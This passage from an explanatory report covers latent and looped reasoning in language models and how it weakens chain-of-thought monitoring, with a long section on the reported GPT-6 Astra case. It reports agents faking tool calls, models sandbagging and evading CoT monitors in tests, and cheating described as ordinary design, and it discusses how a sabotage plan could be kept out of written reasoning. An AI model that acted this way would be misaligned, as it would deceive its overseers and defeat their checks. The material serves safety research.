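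4. The software adds an end-of-thought marker, and the model writes its answer in ordinary text.

For written reasoning, let *x* be the question, *c* the tokens of the chain of thought and *y* the tokens of the answer. The probability of a whole response is then a product over all the tokens:

p(c, y | x) = ∏ₜ p(cₜ | x, c₁ … cₜ₋₁) × ∏ₘ p(yₘ | x, c, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

For latent reasoning, vectors *z* replace the tokens *c*. If *H* is the function that returns the last hidden state, then:

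zₖ = H(x, z₁ … zₖ₋₁), for k = 1 … K

p(y | x, z) = ∏ₘ p(yₘ | x, z, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

The latent version assigns probabilities only to its answer. It samples nothing while it reasons, so the same question always leads to the same latent vectors. A model that reasons in writing can produce different reasoning each time it tries a problem.

In these experiments, the number of latent reasoning steps is usually fixed in advance. Hao and colleagues also tried training a small classifier to end the latent phase, but they mostly used a fixed number of steps because the two methods worked about equally well.

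### Teaching a model to use latent steps

A model can't reason in hidden states without being trained to, because it has only received word vectors as input. This training is difficult because nobody knows what a good latent vector looks like. For written reasoning, developers can train the model to predict each token of example solutions, but there are no example solutions in hidden states. Coconut and two later systems, CODI and SIM-CoT, use written solutions as a substitute, in different ways.

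Coconut replaces the written steps in stages. The model first learns to write out full solutions. In the next stage, latent vectors take the place of the first written step, and the model has to predict the rest of the solution. Each further stage replaces one more step. For arithmetic, Hao and colleagues used two latents per step, so in John's problem two latents would first replace 3 × 400 = 1200, and later four would replace both equations. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the loss at stage *k* compactly as:

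Loss = −log p(sₖ₊₁ … s_M | x, hₖ)

Here *s* stands for the written steps, *M* is their number, and *h*ₖ is the latent state that replaced the first *k* of them. The loss trains the latents only to help the model predict what comes next, so a latent step need not encode the sentence it replaced.

CODI trains in a single stage. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, have one model do two tasks with the same weights. As the teacher, it learns to write out the solution and the answer. As the student, it produces six latent vectors and then the answer. A third loss pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at one position, the colon in "The answer is:", where the teacher has already taken in all the written steps:

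Loss = α · L_teacher + β · L_student + γ · L_align

L_align = (1/M) × Σₗ |h_teacher(l) − h_student(l)|

In the second formula, the sum runs over all *M* layers. The alignment loss changes only the student's states, not the teacher's. Without this loss, GPT-2's accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems fell from 43.7% to 24.5%, not far above the 19.1% it reached with no reasoning at all. Shen and colleagues also had to delete the last step from the teacher's written solutions. That step contains the answer, and if the teacher could copy it, training would do little to make its hidden state summarise the reasoning. With the last step left in, accuracy was 31.7%.

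Neither system supervises each latent step. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SIM-CoT* that this lack of supervision could make training collapse. When they raised the number of latents in a Coconut model from four to five, accuracy dropped to 12.5%. The latents had become almost identical. They held mostly numbers and had lost the operations, such as plus and minus, that connected those numbers.

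Their remedy is a second model, a decoder, that sees only the latent *z*ₖ and has to write out the *k*th step of the solution:

L_step = −Σₖ Σₜ log p(yₖ,ₜ | zₖ, yₖ,₁ … yₖ,ₜ₋₁)

In this formula, *y*ₖ,ₜ is token *t* of written step *k*. The decoder can succeed only if the latent contains the step, and the training signal passes back through the decoder to the model that produced the latent. Developers can add this loss to either Coconut or CODI. They discard the decoder after training, so it adds no computation when the model is in use, though an overseer could keep it to read the latents.

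### How well latent steps replace written ones

The main test for all three systems is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The table gives each system's results from its original paper, with the same base model trained to write its steps or to answer immediately. (The token counts include latents, but the papers differ slightly in whether they count markers and answer tokens.)

| System and base model | Written steps | Latent steps | No steps | Tokens, written / latent |
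|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 42.9% | 34.1% | 16.5% | 25.0 / 8.2 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 44.1% | 43.7% | 19.1% | 25.1 / 8 |
| CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 61.6% | 55.6% | 30.9% | 25.4 / 8 |
| SIM-CoT with Coconut, GPT-2 | 42.7% | 44.8% | 19.1% | 27.6 / 12.2 |
| SIM-CoT with CODI, Llama-3.2-1B | 58.4% | 56.1% | 28.8% | 25.3 / 13.2 |
| SIM-CoT with CODI, Llama-3.2-3B | 71.5% | 62.3% | 38.3% | 27.7 / 7.2 |
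| SIM-CoT with CODI, Llama-3.1-8B | 71.7% | 64.1% | 39.5% | 27.4 / 7.2 |

Latent steps are much better than no steps in every row, but they match or beat written steps only on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. With SIM-CoT, latent steps trail written steps by about 2 points at 1 billion parameters, 9 at 3 billion and 8 at 8 billion. Plain Coconut did worse on large models. On Llama 3-8B, it raised accuracy only from 42.2% without reasoning to 43.6%. Hao and colleagues suggest that the switch to latent steps is harder for larger models because they have had so much training on language.

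The gap varies by test. On three other sets of arithmetic problems that the models hadn't trained on, the 8-billion-parameter SIM-CoT model averaged 65.2%, compared with 62.6% for written steps. Shen and colleagues had earlier found a similar result with GPT-2, which they attribute to less overfitting, since the latent model has no exact text to memorise.

These experiments compare latents only with very short written reasoning. The training solutions contain only equations, so six latents replace about 25 tokens. Shen and colleagues also trained CODI on solutions with the explanations left in, which averaged 60 to 70 tokens. Llama-3.2-1B then scored 49.7% with latents and 54.1% with written reasoning. Frontier reasoning models may write thousands of tokens on one problem, and none of these experiments replaces nearly that many.

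Some of Coconut's accuracy comes from its training schedule rather than its latents. Hao and colleagues ran the same staged schedule without latents, removing the written steps one by one and putting nothing in their place. GPT-2 reached 21.6% on GSM8K this way, and 24.1% when identical "pause" tokens filled the gaps. With real latents it reached 34.1%, so the latents clearly helped on arithmetic.

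The evidence is weaker for Coconut's most striking result, on logic puzzles called ProsQA. The model has to find a path through invented categories linked by statements such as "every shumpus is a rempus". Coconut got 97.0% right, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. Hao and colleagues argue that a latent vector can keep several possible next steps open at once, while a written step commits the model to one. In one puzzle, they made the model switch to text after a single latent vector, and it gave its top-ranked next category a probability of only 0.33. After two latent vectors, it gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch, so it had not committed to the category it had ranked highest at first.

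However, a model given the same staged training scored 95.5% on ProsQA without latents and 96.6% with pause tokens. Even if the search behaviour is real, it accounts for very little of the improvement in accuracy. Hao and colleagues conclude that computational capacity may not be what limits the model on this task.

Ferreira and colleagues found an even clearer case on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Llama-3.2-1B got 68.3% right when it answered immediately, 66.4% with CODI, 64.4% with SIM-CoT and 62.9% after written reasoning. Both latent reasoning methods beat written reasoning but did worse than answering immediately.

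### How much a hidden state can carry

One argument for latent reasoning is that a hidden state has room for far more information than a word. Llama-3.2-1B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one token can carry at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. Its hidden state is a list of 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that comes to:

2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits

CODI's six latents have room for 196,608 bits, while the 25 written tokens they replace can carry at most 425 bits. One hidden state can therefore store about as much as 1,900 tokens.

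These figures are only storage limits, and the model may use a tiny part of the space. In SIM-CoT's failed run, five latents had more total capacity than four, but the vectors were nearly identical and no longer encoded the operations, so they held less of what the model needed.

Small differences between numbers may also be useless in practice. During training, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, add random noise of up to 0.02 in either direction to each number their model carries forward, to keep small errors from building up over a long text. If the numbers lie between −1 and 1, noise of that size leaves about 50 levels that a model could reliably tell apart, or under 6 bits per number instead of 16. A state of 2,048 numbers could then hold at most about 11,500 usable bits. That is still hundreds of times more than a token holds, though a trained model may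 well use only a fraction of it.

A latent vector also contains no facts from outside the question and the model's weights. It is a fixed function of the two, so the model could in principle recompute it from scratch. The vector saves work by carrying intermediate results forward, but its size in bits doesn't indicate how much work it saves. The capacity figure shows that a hidden state has room for a detailed plan, but it is not evidence that any model has put one there.

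### Carrying hidden state through a whole text

In Coconut and its successors, the model reasons silently for a few steps and then writes. In a newer group of designs, the model writes a token at every step, as usual, and also passes a hidden state along with it.

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, call their version a full-bandwidth transformer. An ordinary transformer caches results from every layer for later tokens to attend to, but it feeds only the written token back into the bottom layer.

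Their design sends the last hidden state along too. If *e*ₜ is the vector for the token just written and *h*ₜ₋₁ is the hidden state that produced it, the next input is:

uₜ = (W_H · hₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(W_G · eₜ)

W_H and W_G are matrices the model learns, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors number by number. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token determines how much of each number is kept. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token.

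A reader of such a model's output would still see a normal chain of thought. Wang and colleagues note that the total number of sequential steps doesn't change, because every token takes one pass through the layers with or without the feedback. But the feedback lets a long computation bypass the words, which it would have to go through in an ordinary model. Redwood Research therefore counts the depth of unreadable computation as growing with every token, even though the model also writes text. Wang and colleagues list harder chain-of-thought monitoring among their design's limitations and suggest building probes that read the hidden states directly.

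The main obstacle to reasoning in hidden states is training. Developers can normally train a transformer on all positions of a text at once because they know every input in advance. When the model's hidden state is fed back in as the next input, the input at position 500 depends on the hidden state at position 499, which depends on the one at 498, and so on. Exact training would have to go through the text one token at a time.

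Wang and colleagues avoid this with an approximation. They run the whole text through the model in the ordinary way, shift the resulting hidden states one position to the right, combine them with the tokens, and run the whole text again. Each extra pass lets information travel one more token through the feedback path. Because extra passes are expensive, they trained on 75% of the data with one pass, 22% with two and 3% with three:

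0.75 × 1 + 0.22 × 2 + 0.03 × 3 = 1.28

Training therefore took 28% more computation than usual. With the 3%, the model stayed stable through a test of 1,000 passes, but without it the model became unstable when the feedback ran longer than it had in training. Wang and colleagues don't know exactly why three passes are enough.

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. After instruction tuning, the model with 28% overhead scored 67.9% on GSM8K with the feedback switched off and 71.0% with it on. An ordinary transformer scored 68.4% after the same number of tokens and 70.1% after a trillion. Feedback made less difference on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, where the model scored 46.5% without it and 47.2% with it. The ordinary transformer trained on a trillion tokens scored 50.0%. The benefit is modest, and nobody has shown that it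 persists in larger models. Wang and colleagues expect it to grow with the number of layers, but they haven't tested this.

The effect on text length is perhaps more important for monitoring. Before instruction tuning, the 200-billion-token model often wrote shorter solutions with feedback on, as one would expect if some of the reasoning had moved into the hidden state. The effect was weaker after instruction tuning, or when the prompt contained worked examples. Wang and colleagues think this is because ordinary models produced those examples, so imitating them makes the model write out its reasoning in full again. If they are right, a developer who trained such a model on its own outputs could end up with much less text to monitor.

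Other groups have built variations on this idea. *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) feeds a hidden state from one chosen layer into the layers of the next token. Training processes the whole text, then recomputes alternate positions in two batches, which takes about twice the usual computation. At 1.3 and 2.1 billion parameters, the models still predicted text better than ordinary transformers trained with the same total computation, but they took 9% longer to write each token. The tests covered text prediction and short benchmark questions, so they provide little evidence about long reasoning. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) also trains in parallel, but it passes a state along the text at every layer instead of from only one.

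Zhang (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, goes further and gives up parallel processing of tokens in part of the model. A 48-layer encoder processes the known text all at once. A 48-layer decoder then processes it token by token, carrying its state across both the prompt and the response. After 1,000 tokens, the path through the decoder is 48,000 layers long, and training covers the entire path without approximation. Zhang describes an architecture and a training procedure but states that gains in reasoning and efficiency "remain to be established", so the report shouldn't count as evidence that the approach works at any scale.

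### Why developers want it and what holds it back

The most immediate advantages of reasoning in hidden states are speed and cost. On one graphics processor, Llama-3.2-1B took 0.27 seconds per problem with CODI, 0.73 seconds with written equations and 1.62 seconds with written explanations. Hao and colleagues argue that most tokens in a chain of thought serve to make the sentences fluent, and that a model uses nearly as much computation on each of them as on the few that involve a difficult decision. Even a much smaller saving would be worth a lot of money to a company that serves long chains of thought to millions of people.

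A more speculative attraction is bandwidth, since hidden states could carry more information between reasoning steps than words do. The forum post *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* compares a model that reasons in text to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing things down to keep track of what is going on. The comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because a transformer can still attend to its cached hidden states. According to Redwood Research, companies had begun to explore architectures with this kind of opaque recurrence by September 2026.

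However, systems with a silent phase are still less accurate than written reasoning on most of the larger models, and they are awkward to train. With *n* latents, Coconut needs *n* + 1 sequential passes for every training example. CODI also has to generate its latents one after another during training, and the first latent's only training signal comes from the answer at the end of the chain. Shen and colleagues expect this to become a bigger problem as chains get longer.

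These systems also need written reasoning to learn from. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained Coconut only on questions and answers, it scored 14.4% on GSM8K, slightly worse than a model with no reasoning steps. So far, latent reasoning of this kind is mostly a compressed version of reasoning already written down, which may limit how far it can exceed what models can do in text.

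Designs that write text and carry hidden state at the same time avoid some of these problems. They learn from ordinary text, and approximate training methods have reduced the overhead to between 28% and 100%. One drawback is that full-bandwidth feedback doesn't work with multi-token prediction, a common way to speed up models by having them produce several tokens at once, because each token needs the hidden state of the one before.

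Reinforcement learning is the biggest unknown. Developers often use a batch of attempts from one version of a model to update a slightly newer version. The newer version has to recalculate how likely it would have been to write each token. An ordinary transformer can do this for a whole text in one parallel pass, but with feedback, the newer version would have to rebuild its own hidden states token by token. Wang and colleagues found that about three parallel passes approximate these probabilities well, but they haven't yet used the method to train a model with reinforcement learning.

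## Looped layers and the case of GPT-6 Astra

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it writes each token, so it can do more unwritten computation per token without more weights. This technique, also called recurrent depth, is a milder change than feeding hidden states from one token to the next, because the model still has to write a token after every forward pass. It drew wide public attention to latent reasoning in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used it in a frontier model, GPT-6 Astra.

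### Running the same layers again

An open research model that Geiping and colleagues released in 2025 shows how looping works. Two opening layers turn the text into hidden states, four middle layers run in a loop, and two closing layers turn the result into word scores. For each new token, the model computes:

e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 … r

p = C(sᵣ)

Here *x* is the text so far; P, R and C are the opening, looped and closing layers; and *p* gives the probability of each possible next token. The loop starts from a random state *s*₀ and takes in *e* again on each run, so the model still has access to the text while it revises its working state.

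The number of loops, *r*, is a setting that the operator can change without retraining the model. It determines how many layers the computation passes through before a token comes out:

Effective layers = 2 + 4r + 2

The effective depth is 8 layers with one loop and 2 + 128 + 2 = 132 with 32 loops. The model stores the weights of only eight layers either way, but at 32 loops it does the arithmetic of 132. Looping therefore saves memory, but not computation, compared with an ordinary model of the same effective depth. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) describes the method as a way to use less computing power per prompt. That saving could come indirectly, if a small looped model performs as well as a larger ordinary one or needs to write fewer tokens.

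After its last loop, the model samples a token, and the loop for the next token starts from scratch. The longest unreadable path through a 1,000-token answer is therefore still 132 layers, provided each loop attends only to the states that earlier tokens had reached by the same loop. If the model started each token's loop from the previous token's final state, the path would be 1,000 × 132 = 132,000 layers. The two designs can differ very little in code, but the difference matters a lot for oversight because only the first design forces a long computation to pass through text.

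Looping lets a model do more before it has to write, but it doesn't remove the need to write. One researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) compares it to stacking more layers, except that the number of layers can vary. The comparison is fair for a model with a few loops. But adding real layers means storing and training more weights, while adding loops may need only a different setting, so it would be easier for a developer to add many loops than many layers. Training difficulties probably limit how many loops are useful.

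### The report on Astra and the reaction to it

*The Information* published its report on 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release. Its source, a person with knowledge of the model's development, said that the technique had improved performance and that models using it would reveal less of their thinking. According to the report, this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried about what would happen if developers adopted the technique and pushed it further.

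Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim reports. His longer argument, which Mowshowitz reproduces, was more measured. He wrote that the amount of recurrence in Astra seemed limited, so the model would still depend on written reasoning, though less than before. His biggest concern was that OpenAI would scale up the technique until the model reasoned almost entirely in hidden states.

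Greenblatt took two examples from the Hugging Face incident, which he had helped to investigate. The investigators relied heavily on the chains of thought to work out what a large number of agents had done, and still found it hard. The agents had also faked some of the tool calls in their transcripts. Greenblatt argued that with extensive latent reasoning, they could have planned an elaborate false record of events without any of the planning appearing in their written reasoning.

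Before OpenAI had responded, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies following OpenAI's example and going further.

About four hours after the story appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. He said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and added that CoT monitoring was getting weaker anyway, for reasons unrelated to architecture.

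Pachocki and Greenblatt had signed the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, as had Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that the position paper recommended that developers evaluate and report the property now in dispute.

Pachocki's figure rules out the worst readings of the report, because a model that ran most of its layers 32 times per token would be far deeper than GPT-4. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into an absolute depth, and Pachocki didn't say how OpenAI had calculated the ratio. The figure also doesn't compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. That comparison would better show how much OpenAI had just changed.

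Ordinary growth might have produced a similar depth. Redwood Research's trend for open-weight models implies that depth rises by about 22% a year. Over the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra, that gives:

1.22^3.5 ≈ 2.0

If OpenAI's models followed the same trend, Astra may be no deeper than a conventional model of its generation would have been. Nobody outside the company can check whether they followed it.

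Several critics partly changed their minds, and the argument shifted mostly from Astra's architecture to its successors. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project called the clarification great news, but still thought it very important that companies go no further until they have much better tools for alignment and interpretability. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low and urged him to organise an industry-wide standard. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but worried about a slippery slope towards many loops.

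### What OpenAI's own tests found

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports OpenAI's own tests and some by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| No-CoT time horizon in mathematics (UK AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
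| Following instructions about the chain of thought (UK AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| The same, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught by a CoT-only monitor, with the model told to evade it (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |

A time horizon measures a problem's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Astra could solve half of the competition problems that take a person about 31 minutes, in a single pass and without writing any reasoning. That horizon is more than eight times Sol's. UK AISI warns that the estimate may be too high if some of the problems had leaked into Astra's training data. OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models, including on tasks where it must immediately give a number and so can't work through the problem in its answer.

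The OpenAI figures for instruction-following come from the question-answering part of the CoT-Control suite. They compare chains of thought of similar length, since long ones are harder to control. GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, scored 1.7% at the same length. On a physics problem, Astra wrote its entire chain of thought in alternating upper and lower case and got the right answer. When told not to think about a trivia question, it described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The trivia example is less impressive than it looks, because recalling a name takes hardly any reasoning, but it does show that a chain of thought can have nothing to do with the answer that follows it.

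OpenAI also ran its standard monitorability suite, which doesn't encourage the model to evade monitors. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most chain lengths. Much of the difference came from Astra writing very short chains or none. On several tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length.

Even then, two of the tests showed a gap. On health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that seemed independent of that opinion. On coding tasks it could complete only by cheating, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary modular design, while Sol was more likely to write that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but such reasoning could mislead a monitor whether or not the concealment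 is deliberate.

In the adversarial tests, OpenAI gave Astra a reason to hide. One test told it to break into a honeypot, a fake storage system planted as bait. When the test didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the chain of thought (CoT) caught every successful attack. When a message told Astra that something was reading its CoT, but didn't tell it to avoid detection, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught fewer attacks. Some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the model's actions still caught all of them.

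Seeing a model's actions helps much less with detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model meant it. OpenAI told both models to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to evade detection, a monitor built to look for sandbagging in the chain of thought missed about nine in ten of its deliberate mistakes. On a set of software tasks, the monitor missed all of them. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which also sees actions, caught almost none of either model's sandbagging on the multiple-choice questions. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

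The most encouraging result came from a test in which OpenAI asked the models to secretly solve a mathematics problem while doing a coding job and to hide the answer in the code. It chose problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra often solved them, but a monitor with full access always noticed. OpenAI infers that Astra can't hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, and that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks the model can do without a chain of thought.

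Mowshowitz thinks this inference goes too far. A conspirator who knows that the police read his notebook can still use it to write down train times. Similarly, a model could leave only the incriminating part of a plan out of its text. The mathematics test doesn't cover this case, because the entire side task was out of place in a coding job and the monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant mathematics. A sabotage plan that shares most of its steps with legitimate work would be harder to spot.

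Mowshowitz also objects to OpenAI using readings of Astra's chain of thought as evidence that the model is well aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the number of flags would also fall if a model became harder to monitor without behaving any differently. OpenAI's monitors see actions too, and Astra did better on several tests that don't depend on its reasoning, so the improvement is probably partly real, but the flag count alone can't establish how large it is.

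### Whether looping caused the decline

OpenAI attributes the decline to the model's greater ability, although the timing made looping an obvious possible cause. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at the company, wrote that the decline came from "a jump in intelligence", not from the architecture or direct training on the chain of thought. A more capable model does more in each pass and leaves less for a monitor to read. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) also questions whether looping is related to hidden chains of thought.

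OpenAI's statement in the system card is narrower than Korbak's summary. OpenAI writes that it is "quite confident" architectural changes don't explain the rise in controllability. That is believable, since it isn't obvious why extra loops would make a model better at writing in alternating case. Loops have a clearer connection to no-CoT capability, because they let a model do more steps before it writes, which is what the UK AISI test measures. The card contains no equally clear denial that architectural changes explain that result. OpenAI reports that the two abilities have risen together, so whatever raised one may have contributed to the other.

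The size of the change is the main argument against explaining it by general capability alone. Mowshowitz would have expected a no-CoT horizon of 5 to 9 minutes from Astra's general ability, but the measured horizon was 30.9 minutes, about three to six times as long. His estimate is informal, and contaminated test questions could account for some of the gap, but the jump is still large enough to need an explanation. He also notes that monitorability fell most on tests of behavior a model might conceal, such as destructive actions.

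Doubling the depth could have a bigger effect than the phrase "within a factor of two" suggests. In the rotation experiments by He and colleagues, each doubling of a small transformer's layers almost quadrupled the number of rotations it could follow silently. Those models were trained on one artificial task, so the ratio doesn't carry over to Astra, but the result shows that a modest increase in depth can greatly increase what a model can do silently.

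There are two other possible explanations besides loops and a general gain in ability. Mowshowitz suggests that Astra's pretraining data may have included many descriptions of AI companies reading their models' reasoning. A model could learn from such text that people read its chain of thought. Training might also have accidentally put some pressure on the chain of thought, though OpenAI is fairly confident that there was no significant direct pressure.

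Pachocki himself gives a more complicated account than "a jump in intelligence". In Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay that OpenAI published three days after the release, he describes its ability to rely on CoT monitoring as "progressively diminishing". Mowshowitz quotes him on three causes:

- Models now train in complicated environments where reasoning mixes with messages to people, messages to other AIs and tool use. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between text they train on and reasoning they leave alone.
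- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

Only the last two are plainly gains in ability. The first is about how OpenAI trains its models, which the company could in principle change.

The public evidence doesn't show how much looping contributed. To find out, OpenAI would need to compare looped and unlooped versions of a model with the same data, training and general ability. OpenAI's explanation, that ordinary progress is responsible, is more worrying for the future of monitoring. Companies could agree to stop using looping, but if ordinary progress is the cause, a company that avoids every suspect architecture will still lose the ability to monitor its models, though more slowly.

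### Perplexity and silent reasoning

On 10 November, OpenAI published a broader study, co-authored by Pachocki, of what changes monitorability during a model's development. It used two proxies, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. No-CoT capability indicates how much a model needs to write its reasoning down, which corresponds closely to what Korbak and colleagues call necessity. CoT controllability indicates how far the model can choose what that writing contains. It is a looser guide to propensity, since a model that can control its reasoning may have no inclination to do so.

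The study found that lower perplexity in the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

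The finding on architecture fits the suspicion about loops better than OpenAI's September comments did. It means OpenAI now accepts that a developer's choice of architecture can increase how much a model does without writing it down. The finding doesn't contradict the September comments, which were mainly about controllability.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens:

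Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower perplexity.

A link between perplexity and silent reasoning makes sense because, in pretraining, the model has to predict each token of existing text in one pass, without writing notes first. Suppose a document contains "347 × 28 = 9,716" and no working. A model that can do the multiplication internally will give the correct digits a higher probability, so its perplexity on that line will be lower. The same applies to the last line of a proof or the culprit's name in a detective story. Pretraining therefore directly rewards computation that the model doesn't write down.

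draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that base models with lower perplexity consistently turn into finished models with more no-CoT ability, and notes that changes such as looping can add to the effect. A correlation across models can't show how much of this comes from perplexity itself, because newer models also tend to differ in size, data and design. But the mechanism is straightforward enough that at least part of the relationship is probably causal.

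Developers can leave out loops, but lowering perplexity is the main purpose of pretraining, and a company that stopped doing it would largely stop improving its base models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's internal perplexity measurements later in November and proposed the metric as a basis for shared safety standards. His argument is about the pace of AI progress in general, but if the link between perplexity and no-CoT ability holds, developers could also use the same measurements as an early warning about monitorability, before the model goes through reinforcement learning.

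### Reinforcement learning and controllability

In the November result, Astra's controllability rose over the course of its reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had found in the March tests that controllability fell during such training, most sharply in a small open model. OpenAI says that its previous models had not behaved as Astra did.

Length may explain part of the difference, since Astra writes less than Sol. Reinforcement learning has often made chains longer, which could lower the score without changing the underlying ability. But length can't explain all of it, because Astra was still far ahead when OpenAI compared chains of similar length.

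The kind of training may matter more. A model trained only on problems with checkable answers has no incentive to practise controlling its reasoning. Astra's generation was trained partly on tasks that involve communicating with people and other AIs, which require careful wording. If that skill carries over from messages to private reasoning, reinforcement learning would raise controllability even if no one grades the chain of thought. This hypothesis agrees with Pachocki's account. Model-generated data could have a similar effect if it teaches a new model to imitate an older model's tidy, deliberate text.

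A small model trained on mathematics is therefore a poor guide to a large agent trained on office work, and a developer would have to measure controllability during each major training run. OpenAI has said it is looking for ways to reverse the increase in future models. It hadn't clearly done so by mid-November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, that model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

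Tests by an outside body also suggest this. In its pre-release testing, UK AISI has been tracking the properties that make frontier models monitorable. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected when it published its first warning in May.

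## Reasoning with visible images

Some models use pictures as intermediate steps in their reasoning. This seems less of a threat to oversight than passing hidden states from one step to the next, because people can look at the pictures. But a picture often leaves out the part of the reasoning an overseer most needs, and models don't always use the pictures they request or draw.

### One maze, three arrangements

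Suppose a model has to cross a three-by-three grid from the top left square to the bottom right one. There are traps in the top right square, the left square of the middle row and the middle square of the bottom row. The only safe route is right, down, right, down.

In the simplest arrangement, which researchers call "thinking about images", the model reasons only in text. A vision encoder divides the maze into patches and turns each patch into an image token, which the model takes in along with the question. Everything after that is text:

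maze and question → text → answer

A model solving a maze might write that there is a trap below the start, so it has to go right first. A monitor can read this ordinary chain of thought and check its claims against the maze. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) uses this kind of check. A judge reads the chain sentence by sentence and marks the whole chain unfaithful if any sentence misdescribes an important detail.

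In the second arrangement, "thinking with images", the model edits the picture with tools between text steps. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, works this way:

maze and question → text → tool request → edited picture → text → answer

For the maze, the model might write that it is unsure about the middle row and request a crop of it by coordinates. Software cuts out that row, enlarges it and returns it as new image tokens. The model then writes that the left square is a trap and the other two are free, and either answers or requests another edit. Other tools can draw on the picture, for example to mark a planned route.

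A crop shows where the model looked but not what it concluded. Without the sentence that follows the crop, a monitor would know that the model had examined the middle row, but not whether it had noticed the trap. But a crop is a poor place to hide a message, because anyone with the original picture and the coordinates can recreate it exactly. In a picture of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, the coordinates are four 12-bit numbers, or 48 bits in total, which is less than the capacity of three text tokens.

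In the third arrangement, the model generates new pictures:

maze and question → text → new picture → text → answer

*Sketch, Don't Paint* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes several such systems. Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought draws the state of the task at each step, so this maze would take four pictures, each with the marker one square further on. ThinkMorph, a model that produces both text and images, draws the whole route in one picture, reads that picture back in, then answers. Wan-R1 generates a video of a ball rolling through the maze, and software reads the route from the frames.

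A generated picture shows a state but not the reason for a choice. If the third picture has the marker in the right-hand square of the middle row, a monitor can see that the model went right, but not whether it did so to avoid the trap below. This hardly matters in a maze, but it would if an agent working on someone's computer drew the screen with one folder highlighted. The picture wouldn't show whether the agent meant to open the folder or delete it.

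Generated pictures can also contain things that were not in the input. In *Reversing the Flow* (2026), a model sharpens a blurred picture or extends it beyond its edges before answering. The result is the model's guess at what the scene looks like, and a monitor could easily mistake it for evidence.

### Whether crops affect the answer

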